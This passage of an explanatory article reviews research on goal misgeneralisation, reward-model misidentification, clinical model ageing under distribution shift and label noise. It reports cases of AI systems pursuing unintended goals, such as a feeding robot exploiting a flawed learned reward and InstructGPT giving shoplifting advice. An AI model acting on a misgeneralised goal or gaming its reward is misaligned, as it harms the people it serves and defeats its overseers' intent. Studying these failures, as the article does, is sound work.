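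Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position scored 0.9999, while paths that moved at random until they met a memorised route scored about 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths using hand-written rules, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

For the intervention test, the best evidence comes from a similar maze agent that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the agent's network tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11%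 when it was in the same place. Changing just one activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a spot the researchers chose, though they could not steer it to every spot.

These edits explain only part of why the agent moves towards the cheese, the intended goal, because moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more strongly than any edit did. They don't explain why it moves towards the corner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports stronger control in a box-pushing game, where edits to an agent's internal plan changed its behaviour over whole episodes.

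### Ambiguous data and wrong labels

CoinRun contains no label noise, because the agent received a reward exactly when it reached the coin. But "collect the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same reward on every training level. Shah and colleagues call such feedback "underspecified" rather than incorrect.

When moderators misread dialect, a filter has to learn the wrong rule to score best on their labels, whereas the CoinRun agent could have learned the right goal without losing any reward. The site therefore has to correct its labels, while the game's designers need new levels in which the two goals lead to different places. More data of the same kind would not help in either case.

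The goal an agent learns from ambiguous data depends on what its network and training method pick up most easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more than colour in their experiments, although both teams used the same training algorithm and the same general type of network.

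Label noise can also add to ambiguity about the intended goal. If only 2% of levels show that the coin matters, wrong rewards in those levels could remove the evidence for the right goal while leaving the other 98% of the data untouched.

Outside the laboratory, it may be impossible to tell from a model's behaviour whether its objective has changed or it has lost accuracy. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training, so that "give an informative answer" fitted its data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers had disagreed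 and that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy. Any of these explanations could account for the advice, and only the training records could show which is correct.

An agent can come close to the best average score while pursuing the wrong goal, for instance if the levels that expose the mistake are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this ambiguity by training agents to keep their worst expected regret small, where regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score. The paper proves that this rules out goal misgeneralisation if the training succeeds. In its experiments, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

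### Rewards that latch on to the wrong feature

In CoinRun, the true reward was present throughout training. When developers can't write down the true reward, they train the agent on a reward model's scores instead. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the reward model learns the wrong feature. They worked with simulated robots and generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward, so they could compare the learned reward with the true one.

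| Robot's task | Test comparisons that the learned reward got right | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every example showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. Both distances shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but once it passes the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling below zero while the absolute distance grows. So the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head.

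This came from a mistake in the learned reward, not from poor training of the robot. Under the learned reward, the robot's behaviour scored 277 on average, while the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward scored 124. The robot was very good at maximising the reward it had been given, so its learned objective matched its training target.

Noise made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues tested several kinds of imperfect preferences, including random flips of 10% of the choices and choices that were less reliable when the two options were close in value. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. With unlimited data, these errors would not change the order of the options, but in a limited dataset they can obscure the small differences that distinguish the right feature from one that merely accompanies it. This is probably how even random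 errors can lead a model to learn a wrong objective, which a test on familiar data won't reveal.

Reward models for chatbots have similar faults. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) identifies length and style as features that can raise an answer's score without making it better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries to reduce ambiguity about which feature mattered by attaching a written reason to each choice, such as "avoids collisions". Another unexplained choice of the same kind would not reduce that ambiguity. After a distribution shift, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

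### Do models have objectives at all?

A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still object to the word "objective". A message filter doesn't plan or pursue anything, so "flags abuse and dialect" may describe it completely. Shah and colleagues don't require a model to represent a goal internally. They are willing to say that an image classifier has the wrong goal if it recognises wolves by the snow around them. Under that definition, "objective" is almost another name for the rule that connects inputs to outputs.

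Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained further models to tell from a classifier's parameters which task it had learned. The further models did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique internal signature. The argument about the mouse is stronger than the experiment, which shows only that raw parameters are hard to read. Running the classifiers on a few examples would presumably have revealed their tasks, and Mini's team got its results by changing activations while the network ran.

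The maze agent does support the sceptics in another way, because no simple goal, such as reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, fully describes its behaviour. Mini and colleagues found that in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, it went to the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was near.

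Limited skill can also look like a different goal, or hide one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger grids with more walls, which suggests limited skill. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures models' abilities separately from their use of them, and finds that most models do not fully use the abilities they have. Worse answers from a chatbot are thus weak evidence of lost ability, including in the dispute over whether ChatGPT declined.

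Even perfect knowledge of a system's goal may not be enough to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical system that always picks the treatment with the better expected outcome. In its training data, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The system is then used for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit the original data equally well but give different results for these new patients. In one, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%, while in the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who has seen only the system's past behaviour can't tell which model it relies on, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. A bad choice after conditions change may therefore come from a wrong model of the world, even if the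 objective is right.

The reply to the sceptics is that attributing objectives to a system is useful for predicting its behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals, only how well that description fits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures the fit by how accurately one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given reward. Bellot and colleagues also think attributing goals has predictive power, and they prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out particular choices in a new setting. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using goals as a heuristic if researchers state their assumptions.

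The distinction matters in practice even for the message filter. Two filters can be equally accurate today, but the one that flags dialect will do much worse if the site expands into the region where people speak it, and measuring today's accuracy won't reveal that.

Brown and Young provide the broadest test of whether objectives predict behaviour under shift. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, 96 of them on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training, using 276 different pairs and 100 runs for each. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, much like a chess rating, and left some pairs out when fitting the scores. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the left-out pairs, whereas guessing would be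 right about half the time.

The agents' preferences also reflected their training history. Agents were still drawn to features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals alone. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. They used one type of network and one training algorithm, in simple mazes, and ran each agent's training only once, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

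## Why does a model that never changes get worse over time?

A frozen model gets worse because the data it meets keep changing while its rule stays the same. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and Pₜ(x, y) for the distribution of inputs and correct answers at time t. Then

average error at time t = average of loss(f(x), y) over Pₜ(x, y)

The model f stays the same over time, so its average error can change only if the data distribution Pₜ changes. A message filter from 2019 would do as well today on messages from 2019 as it did then. How the data change determines how quickly real models get worse and which of their abilities declines first.

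### Ageing in simulated deployments

The broadest measurements come from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). They defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained, and collected 32 datasets from four industries. The models had to predict the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 stocks.

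They tried four standard types of model on each dataset. Ridge regression uses a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees. XGBoost also uses trees, but builds each one to correct the errors of those before it. The fourth type was a neural network.

For each combination of dataset and model type, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year of data, and measured its mean squared error. They then measured the error again on data from a random later date and divided it by the initial error, so a ratio of 2 means the squared error doubled. They kept only combinations in which the model predicted well at the start, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome, and left out datasets with abrupt jumps.

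Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the combinations of dataset and model type they tested, which is 116 or 117 out of 128. People often misquote this figure as the share of AI models in use that get worse. All of the deployments were simulations, and all of the models predicted a single number. Many of the combinations resemble each other, because 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports and stocks. Vela and colleagues also don't state how much the error had to rise to count as degradation, so it is hard to judge from the figure how serious the problem was.

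The patterns of decline are more informative than the percentage. Some models declined slowly; their errors grew at most linearly and occasionally shrank. Others failed suddenly. A neural network that predicted the weather stayed accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a ridge regression with the same training and test data stayed accurate for several years. In a third pattern, the typical error remained fairly low but the gap between the better and worse results widened. Anyone who monitored only the typical error would have missed this change.

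Errors also followed the seasons in some datasets. Prediction errors for flight delays and patient waiting times rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the delays and waiting times themselves had no visible seasonal pattern. When the researchers trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors fluctuated more. A longer training period covers more of the cycle but also includes older data that may no longer apply.

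Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, because some models coped with obvious drift while others failed on data that looked stable. Their results show that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that a plot of the outcome over time is a poor guide to when a model will fail. But they can't show that a frozen model ages when its data stay the same, because its expected error would then be constant. A change too small to notice in a plot can still break a particular model. For example, a random forest predicts averages of outcomes from its training data, so if it predicts a share price directly, it can never forecast a price above the highest in that data. Modest, steady growth would eventually make it fail, whereas a ridge regression could follow the trend.

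### Ranking patients and stating their risk

The best records of how deployed models' accuracy changes over time come from medicine, where researchers separate two kinds of accuracy. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank patients correctly by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or c-statistic. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. With a well-calibrated model, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome.

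A model can rank patients well while getting every probability wrong, which matters when doctors act on the probability. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many patients will have unnecessary biopsies, even if it ranks patients well.

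Van Calster and colleagues report that calibration is usually more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of time and place. Bayes' rule gives one reason. For a patient with characteristics x,

odds of the outcome = [P(x | outcome) / P(x | no outcome)] × [P(outcome) / P(no outcome)]

Label shift occurs when, for example, an illness becomes rarer but the people with and without it look the same as before. Only the base rate changes, so every patient's odds of having the illness fall by the same proportion. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same. So does the AUROC, because it compares patients who have the illness with patients who don't, and neither group looks different. But the risks that a frozen model predicts are now all too high.

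Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues trained several types of model to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, using patients admitted in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but all of the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, that fall would have multiplied everyone's odds of injury by 0.79, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had an actual risk of about 16.5%.

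Patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission, using veterans' hospital data. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but lost calibration, and they overestimated risk more as the outcomes became rarer. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than most of the regression models. For kidney injury, the methods began to differ when the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changed, so label shift explains only part of the decline.

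### Thirteen years of EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE, a 1999 formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, became outdated because surgery got safer. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked patients who died as higher risk than those who survived, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no consistent decline.

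Predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older patients and more people who had recently had a heart attack. Better anaesthesia and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to accept such patients. The same improvements would also have made each operation safer, which a formula from 1999 couldn't take into account.

The gap between predicted and actual mortality also widened among patients of similar ages, so an older population can't be the whole explanation. In *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers British operations from 2002 to 2016, the average predicted risk for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. For patients aged 80 or over, predicted risk went from 14.2% to 15.0%, while mortality halved from 8.9% to 4.4%. The older group shows the improvement in care more clearly because its predicted risk changed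 so little.

An outdated formula can make poor hospitals look good. Suppose an auditor in 2011 had compared each hospital's death rate with EuroSCORE's predictions. The formula predicted a rate of 7.6% for a hospital with typical patients, but the average was actually 2.8%. A hospital with typical patients and a rate of 5% would therefore have seemed better than expected, even though its rate was well above average. EuroSCORE II did not replace the formula until 2012. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that such delays can lead to wrong decisions and harm before anyone corrects the model.

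Poor calibration doesn't always come from ageing. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that 7.9% of 1,486 heart operations between 2019 and early 2026 ended in death at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II had predicted 3.1%. It underestimated deaths in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no significant trend. Because the model fitted this centre badly from the first year of the study, comparing predictions with outcomes in a single year could not have shown whether it had aged or had never suited the hospital.

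### Hospital systems in daily use

Most studies of model ageing apply a model to old records, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that clinicians were using at one large healthcare organisation. The organisation left the systems' parameters and decision thresholds unchanged for 18 to 24 months. Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by its slope, which is 1 when the predictions are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. Each cell in the table gives the figures for before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

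| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the slope had dropped by 13% within six months while the AUROC had hardly moved. The scan-based system is an exception because its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the system lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, while its slope fell by only 14%.

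Label shift can't explain much of this decline, because the outcomes stayed about as common as before. The share of patients who needed a transfer to intensive care, for example, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. The decline coincided with problems in the data feed. Data arrived later, and more inputs were missing when the systems made their predictions, especially recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. In all four systems, missing inputs were more strongly associated with poor calibration than changes in patient demographics were. These associations come from a single organisation and don't prove that the missing data caused the decline. But the explanation is plausible, because a model that lacks a patient's latest blood test may score that patient differently even if their condition is the same.

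Problems with the data feed are visible at once, but confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient system can take up to eight weeks. Many hospitals don't monitor either. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) observe in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that model maintenance has long relied by default on complaints from users.

Some models last for years. Davis and colleagues checked a formula at Vanderbilt that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. After a local adjustment, it held up from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year there were perhaps fewer readmissions than it predicted, which could mean either that its calibration was slipping or that the hospital was getting better at preventing them. (A model whose warnings lead doctors to prevent the outcome creates the same ambiguity.)

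### When the ranking fails first

Calibration doesn't always get worse first. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trained five new models on British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. All five got worse at ranking patients. Based on the fitted trends, AUROC fell over the 27 months by about 0.04 for the neural network and 0.01 for the random forest. The calibration of the logistic regression, the type of model that EuroSCORE uses, showed no clear decline. But fewer than 3% of the patients died, so almost all of the predicted risks were small and the average gap between predicted and actual risk could not grow much.

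A staffing change can reverse a model's ranking. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre reorganised its staff, models trained on basic information from before the change had an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.38. At 0.32, a model scores a caller who waited above one who hung up in about two out of three comparisons, so reversing its scores would have made it fairly useful. This was concept shift, because features once associated with hanging up had become associated with waiting. Adding data on the centre's operations raised one old model's AUROC to 0.715, probably because those data captured some of what had changed.

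### What recalibration and retraining restore

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing its ranking. A common method uses the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

An analyst chooses a and b to fit recent patients. Changing a raises or lowers all the risks together, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them in. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order of risk. For EuroSCORE in 2011, setting b to 1 and reducing everyone's odds by about 65% would have brought the average prediction down from 7.6% to roughly the true 2.8%. A patient's stated risk of 20% would have dropped to about 8%.

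Recalibration does not restore any lost ability to rank cases by risk. For example, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model of drug-resistant hospital infections trained on only 210 cases. On patients from 2024, the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 6 percentage points to 35. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, rose from 0.088 to 0.326, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by giving every patient a risk of 50%. Recalibration with a more flexible curve removed almost the whole gap, though a result so close to perfect suggests that the researchers tested the correction on the same patients they had fitted it to. Even so, the Brier score only improved to 0.207, so the corrected model was still a poor guide to individual patients.

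Retraining can also restore the ranking, because the model learns how the inputs currently relate to the outcome. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that a heart surgery risk model needed this kind of update because some risk factors, such as poor function of the heart's left ventricle, had become less dangerous than the fixed formula assumed. Adjusting every patient's risk by the same rule would not have corrected the weights of individual factors.

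The most detailed comparison of retraining schedules comes from a children's hospital in Perth. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses 409,307 emergency visits from 2018 to 2024 to simulate a model that predicts which children will be admitted. The children's probabilities are added up to forecast the day's admissions, so three children with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 add 1.2 admissions to the forecast.

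Without retraining, the average error in this forecast grew from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, more than a quarter of the hospital's daily admissions, while the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. With weekly retraining, the bed error fell from 2.5 to 1.8, and the AUROC ended at 0.838. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly, but yearly was clearly worse. The frozen model's main problem began in January 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia and the model started predicting too few admissions. EuroSCORE's predictions were instead too high, so the direction of the error depends on what changes.

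Retraining on a long history can produce a model that is already out of date. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model trained on all five will be calibrated to the middle of the period, about two and a half years before its release. Training on a shorter period reduces this lag but leaves fewer patients to learn from. Either way, the hospital needs reliable recent outcomes, and Vela and colleagues list the need for constant access to them among the practical obstacles to regular retraining.

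### Has an ageing model's objective changed?

A frozen model's objective can't change, because the model always responds to the same input in the same way. EuroSCORE would have given two patients with identical records the same risk in 2001 and 2011. Its errors could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a changed objective, because it still ranked patients as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk, which is the pattern the direction test is meant to detect. To rule out a changed objective, an engineer can run the model again on the original inputs. If it reproduces its old outputs, the cause lies in the new data or in the software that delivers them.

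EuroSCORE's effect on anyone who relied on it did change. Suppose a hospital had refused to operate on patients with a predicted risk above 10%. With the same model and the same rule, it would have turned away a growing share of its patients as predictions rose, even though heart surgery was becoming safer for them.

Retraining may change a model's objective, because the new parameters may encode a different rule. Freezing a model only preserves the objective it already had, including any fault it learned in training, such as the message filter's tendency to flag dialect.

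## How can label noise stay hidden until the inputs change?

Label noise can stay hidden when a model memorises wrong labels using features irrelevant to its task. On familiar data, the effects of these features mostly cancel out, so test accuracy may hardly drop. If the inputs later change so that many of these features shift at once, their effects add up and the model starts to fail. A frozen model can get worse after a shift for many other reasons, but here label noise makes the decline steeper.

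### The usual pattern and its reversal

Developers usually choose between models by testing them on familiar (in-distribution) data, because the models that do best there usually also do best on shifted (out-of-distribution) data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) review the evidence in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Miller and colleagues found an almost systematic linear relationship between accuracy on the two kinds of data, once suitably rescaled. A later survey by Wenzel and colleagues found datasets without this pattern, but none in which it reversed. Language models also tend to follow the pattern, according to *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025).

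*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that label noise can reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on shifted data. When this happens, a site that chooses its message filter by testing candidates on last month's messages would tend to pick one of the worst filters for a new community of users.

### From wrong labels to irrelevant features

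Suppose a moderator accidentally marks an obvious threat as acceptable. The threatening wording indicates abuse, so a filter can fit this label only by using other details, such as the message's three commas, its mention of a tram and the hour it was posted. These details are irrelevant to abuse, but together they may distinguish the message from others. A filter that memorises thousands of wrong labels therefore gives some weight to many irrelevant features.

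Suppose the filter adds up weighted features and flags any message that scores above zero. The relevant words in a typical abusive message contribute 2 points. The filter also uses 100 irrelevant features, each with a weight of 0.1. These features vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1, so their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 point. The message's total score therefore falls below zero only about 2% of the time.

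Then a new community joins, and its habits shift every irrelevant feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift subtracts only 0.05 points, but together they subtract 5. The average score of these abusive messages falls from 2 to −3, and the filter misses nearly all of them.

### The theorem

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general result for models that add up weighted features in this way. They assume that the true label depends only on the relevant features and that the shift leaves those alone. Let k be the number of irrelevant features the model uses. The theorem has three conditions:

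- The weights on the irrelevant features are neither negligible nor enormous. Their sizes all lie between τ and M.
- The shift works against the model. On average, giving more say to features with larger weights, the irrelevant features move by at least γ in the harmful direction.
- The model's scores are not too high. The highest score, C, is at most kτγ, which is the least that the average shift takes off.

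Under these conditions, a message that scored above zero before the shift falls to zero or below with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here σ measures how much the shift in each feature varies from message to message. If k = 100, τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, then Γ is 4.5 and at least 98.9% of the flagged messages get through. With 50 irrelevant features instead of 100, Γ is 0.25 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 22%.

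Label noise does not appear in the bound and matters only because it can make the condition on the weights true, which has been only partly proved. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model that fits noisy labels exactly, at least one irrelevant feature gets a large weight. But the bound requires all k weights to be sizeable, and the evidence for that comes from a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones. As the noise rate rose in the simulation, the model used more of the irrelevant features and gave them larger weights.

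The shift in the simulation was also unusually harsh. The researchers used the trained model's weights to move each irrelevant feature in the direction that hurt the model. When they turned the shift away from this worst direction, the reversal persisted up to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the usual pattern returned as the angle approached 90. They argue that an exact right angle is very unlikely and that the theorem applies with even a slight tilt. But in 300 dimensions, a random direction is typically within a few degrees of a right angle to any given direction, so an arbitrary shift would probably do little harm of this kind. The danger is greater when the shift affects a feature that many models are likely to use.

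### Coloured digits and satellite images

Such a feature is often a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data by accident. In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted whether a digit was below five. They corrupted some of the labels and trained small networks of different widths until they fitted every label. The test digits had correct labels, but colour matched the label in only 10% of them. At low noise rates, networks that were more accurate on familiar inputs were also more accurate on shifted ones. At higher noise rates the relationship reversed, even though the training method was meant to cope with shifts.

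The larger experiment used satellite images of five kinds of place, such as smokestacks and military facilities. In 90% of the training images, each kind came from its own part of the world, so a network could guess the kind of place from the look of the region. The researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and trained about 400 networks of various designs and settings. If the corruption spread evenly over the classes, the right label was still at least four times as common as any wrong one, so the noise did not change the training target. The shifted test images came from a later period.

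| Training runs | Relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, all fitted exactly | Negative |
| Clean labels, all fitted exactly | Positive |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy labels, no link between region and label | Almost none |

The reversal thus needed both noise and a shortcut, and it disappeared when the networks did not fully memorise the noise. Some of the runs that did not fit every label had stopped early, but others used narrower networks or stronger weight penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping early. The relationships also show only which networks did better than others, not how much the noise reduced accuracy.

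Reversals can have causes other than noise. Teney and colleagues found one without adding any noise in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, accuracy on shifted data tended to fall as accuracy on familiar data rose. They also found some degree of reversal in four of five other datasets. Earlier surveys could miss this pattern because they pooled different networks trained for a fixed time. When Teney and colleagues pooled their own results this way, the reversal was no longer visible.

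### Why more data can make things worse

In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, larger training sets always improved accuracy on familiar data. They also improved accuracy on shifted data when the labels were clean, but reduced it when 20% of the labels were flipped. At that rate, 300 examples contain about 60 wrong labels and 3,000 contain about 600. The more wrong labels the model fits, the more weight it puts on irrelevant features. Extra data compensate for random noise when a model follows the majority label, but not when it memorises each label.

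Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion about data. They studied a shortcut that agrees with the true label in a share s of the training examples, where a share e of the labels is flipped at random. A model that uses the real feature has to memorise only the flipped labels, or a share e. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise every label that the shortcut gets wrong, or a share se + (1 − s)(1 − e). With n training examples, the difference is

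extra examples to memorise = n(1 − s)(1 − 2e)

Suppose the shortcut works for 99% of 1,000 training examples. With clean labels, a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise 10 more examples than one that uses the real feature. If 25% of the labels are randomly flipped, it has to memorise only 5 more. This noise halves the real feature's advantage, while the shortcut remains as easy to learn. Qiao and Low prove that a linear model whose training favours small weights will rely on the shortcut when doing so reduces the weights by more than memorising the extra examples increases them. A larger training set contains more examples that the shortcut gets wrong, which favours the real feature. In their simulation, more training data reduced errors for every group, including the minority for which the shortcut fails.

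The two results differ because the studies tested different shifts. Qiao and Low changed how often the shortcut works and left the irrelevant features unchanged, whereas Sanyal and colleagues shifted the irrelevant features in a direction that increases the model's errors. More data can help a model avoid relying on a shortcut, but can also lead it to memorise more noise, which a shift can then expose.

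### Small changes made on purpose

An attacker can expose memorised noise without waiting for the inputs to shift. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly become more vulnerable to tiny adversarial changes to the input, even if their ordinary test accuracy stays high. A memorised mistake can create a small region in which the model gives the wrong answer, and a slight edit may move a nearby input into it. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the true rule is robust to such changes.

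In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that, with enough training data, any model that fits every noisy label can be pushed into a wrong answer by a small change to the input, for at least a quarter of inputs. If it takes N small regions to cover all possible inputs and a share η of labels is wrong, the number of examples required grows roughly as N/η. For images, N is so large that the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ handwritten digits to explain an effect that appears in practice with 50,000, so real networks must be more fragile than the theorem guarantees. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks extend each memorised error to too many neighbouring inputs.

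Random label noise seems to do more harm here than human mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as hard to fool as ones trained on clean labels, while uniformly random errors at the same rate made networks clearly easier to fool. People tend to mislabel unusual images, so their errors affect few similar images.

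*A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) reports a similar difference for programs that warn when an input is unlike the training data. Label noise made these programs less reliable, and evenly spread artificial noise tended to do so more than real noise. A site that relies on such a program might therefore get no warning when its inputs change.

### Stopping before the noise is memorised

Stopping training early keeps a network from learning much of this noise because memorisation comes late, a pattern that *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports with theory and experiments. But a developer who watches only accuracy on familiar kinds of input may not see when to stop. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) flipped 25% of the labels in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. As training went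 on, accuracy on familiar kinds of picture held steady, while accuracy on an unfamiliar kind gradually fell and the network fitted more of the wrong labels.

A rough alternative, which requires an estimate of the noise rate, is to watch how many training labels the network reproduces. If 25% are wrong at random, a network that matches 90% must have memorised some errors. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) looks for a sign of memorisation in the adjustments that individual examples would make to the network during training, which might eventually provide a more direct signal. Stopping early may also prevent the network from learning rare examples with correct labels, such as harmless messages in an uncommon dialect.

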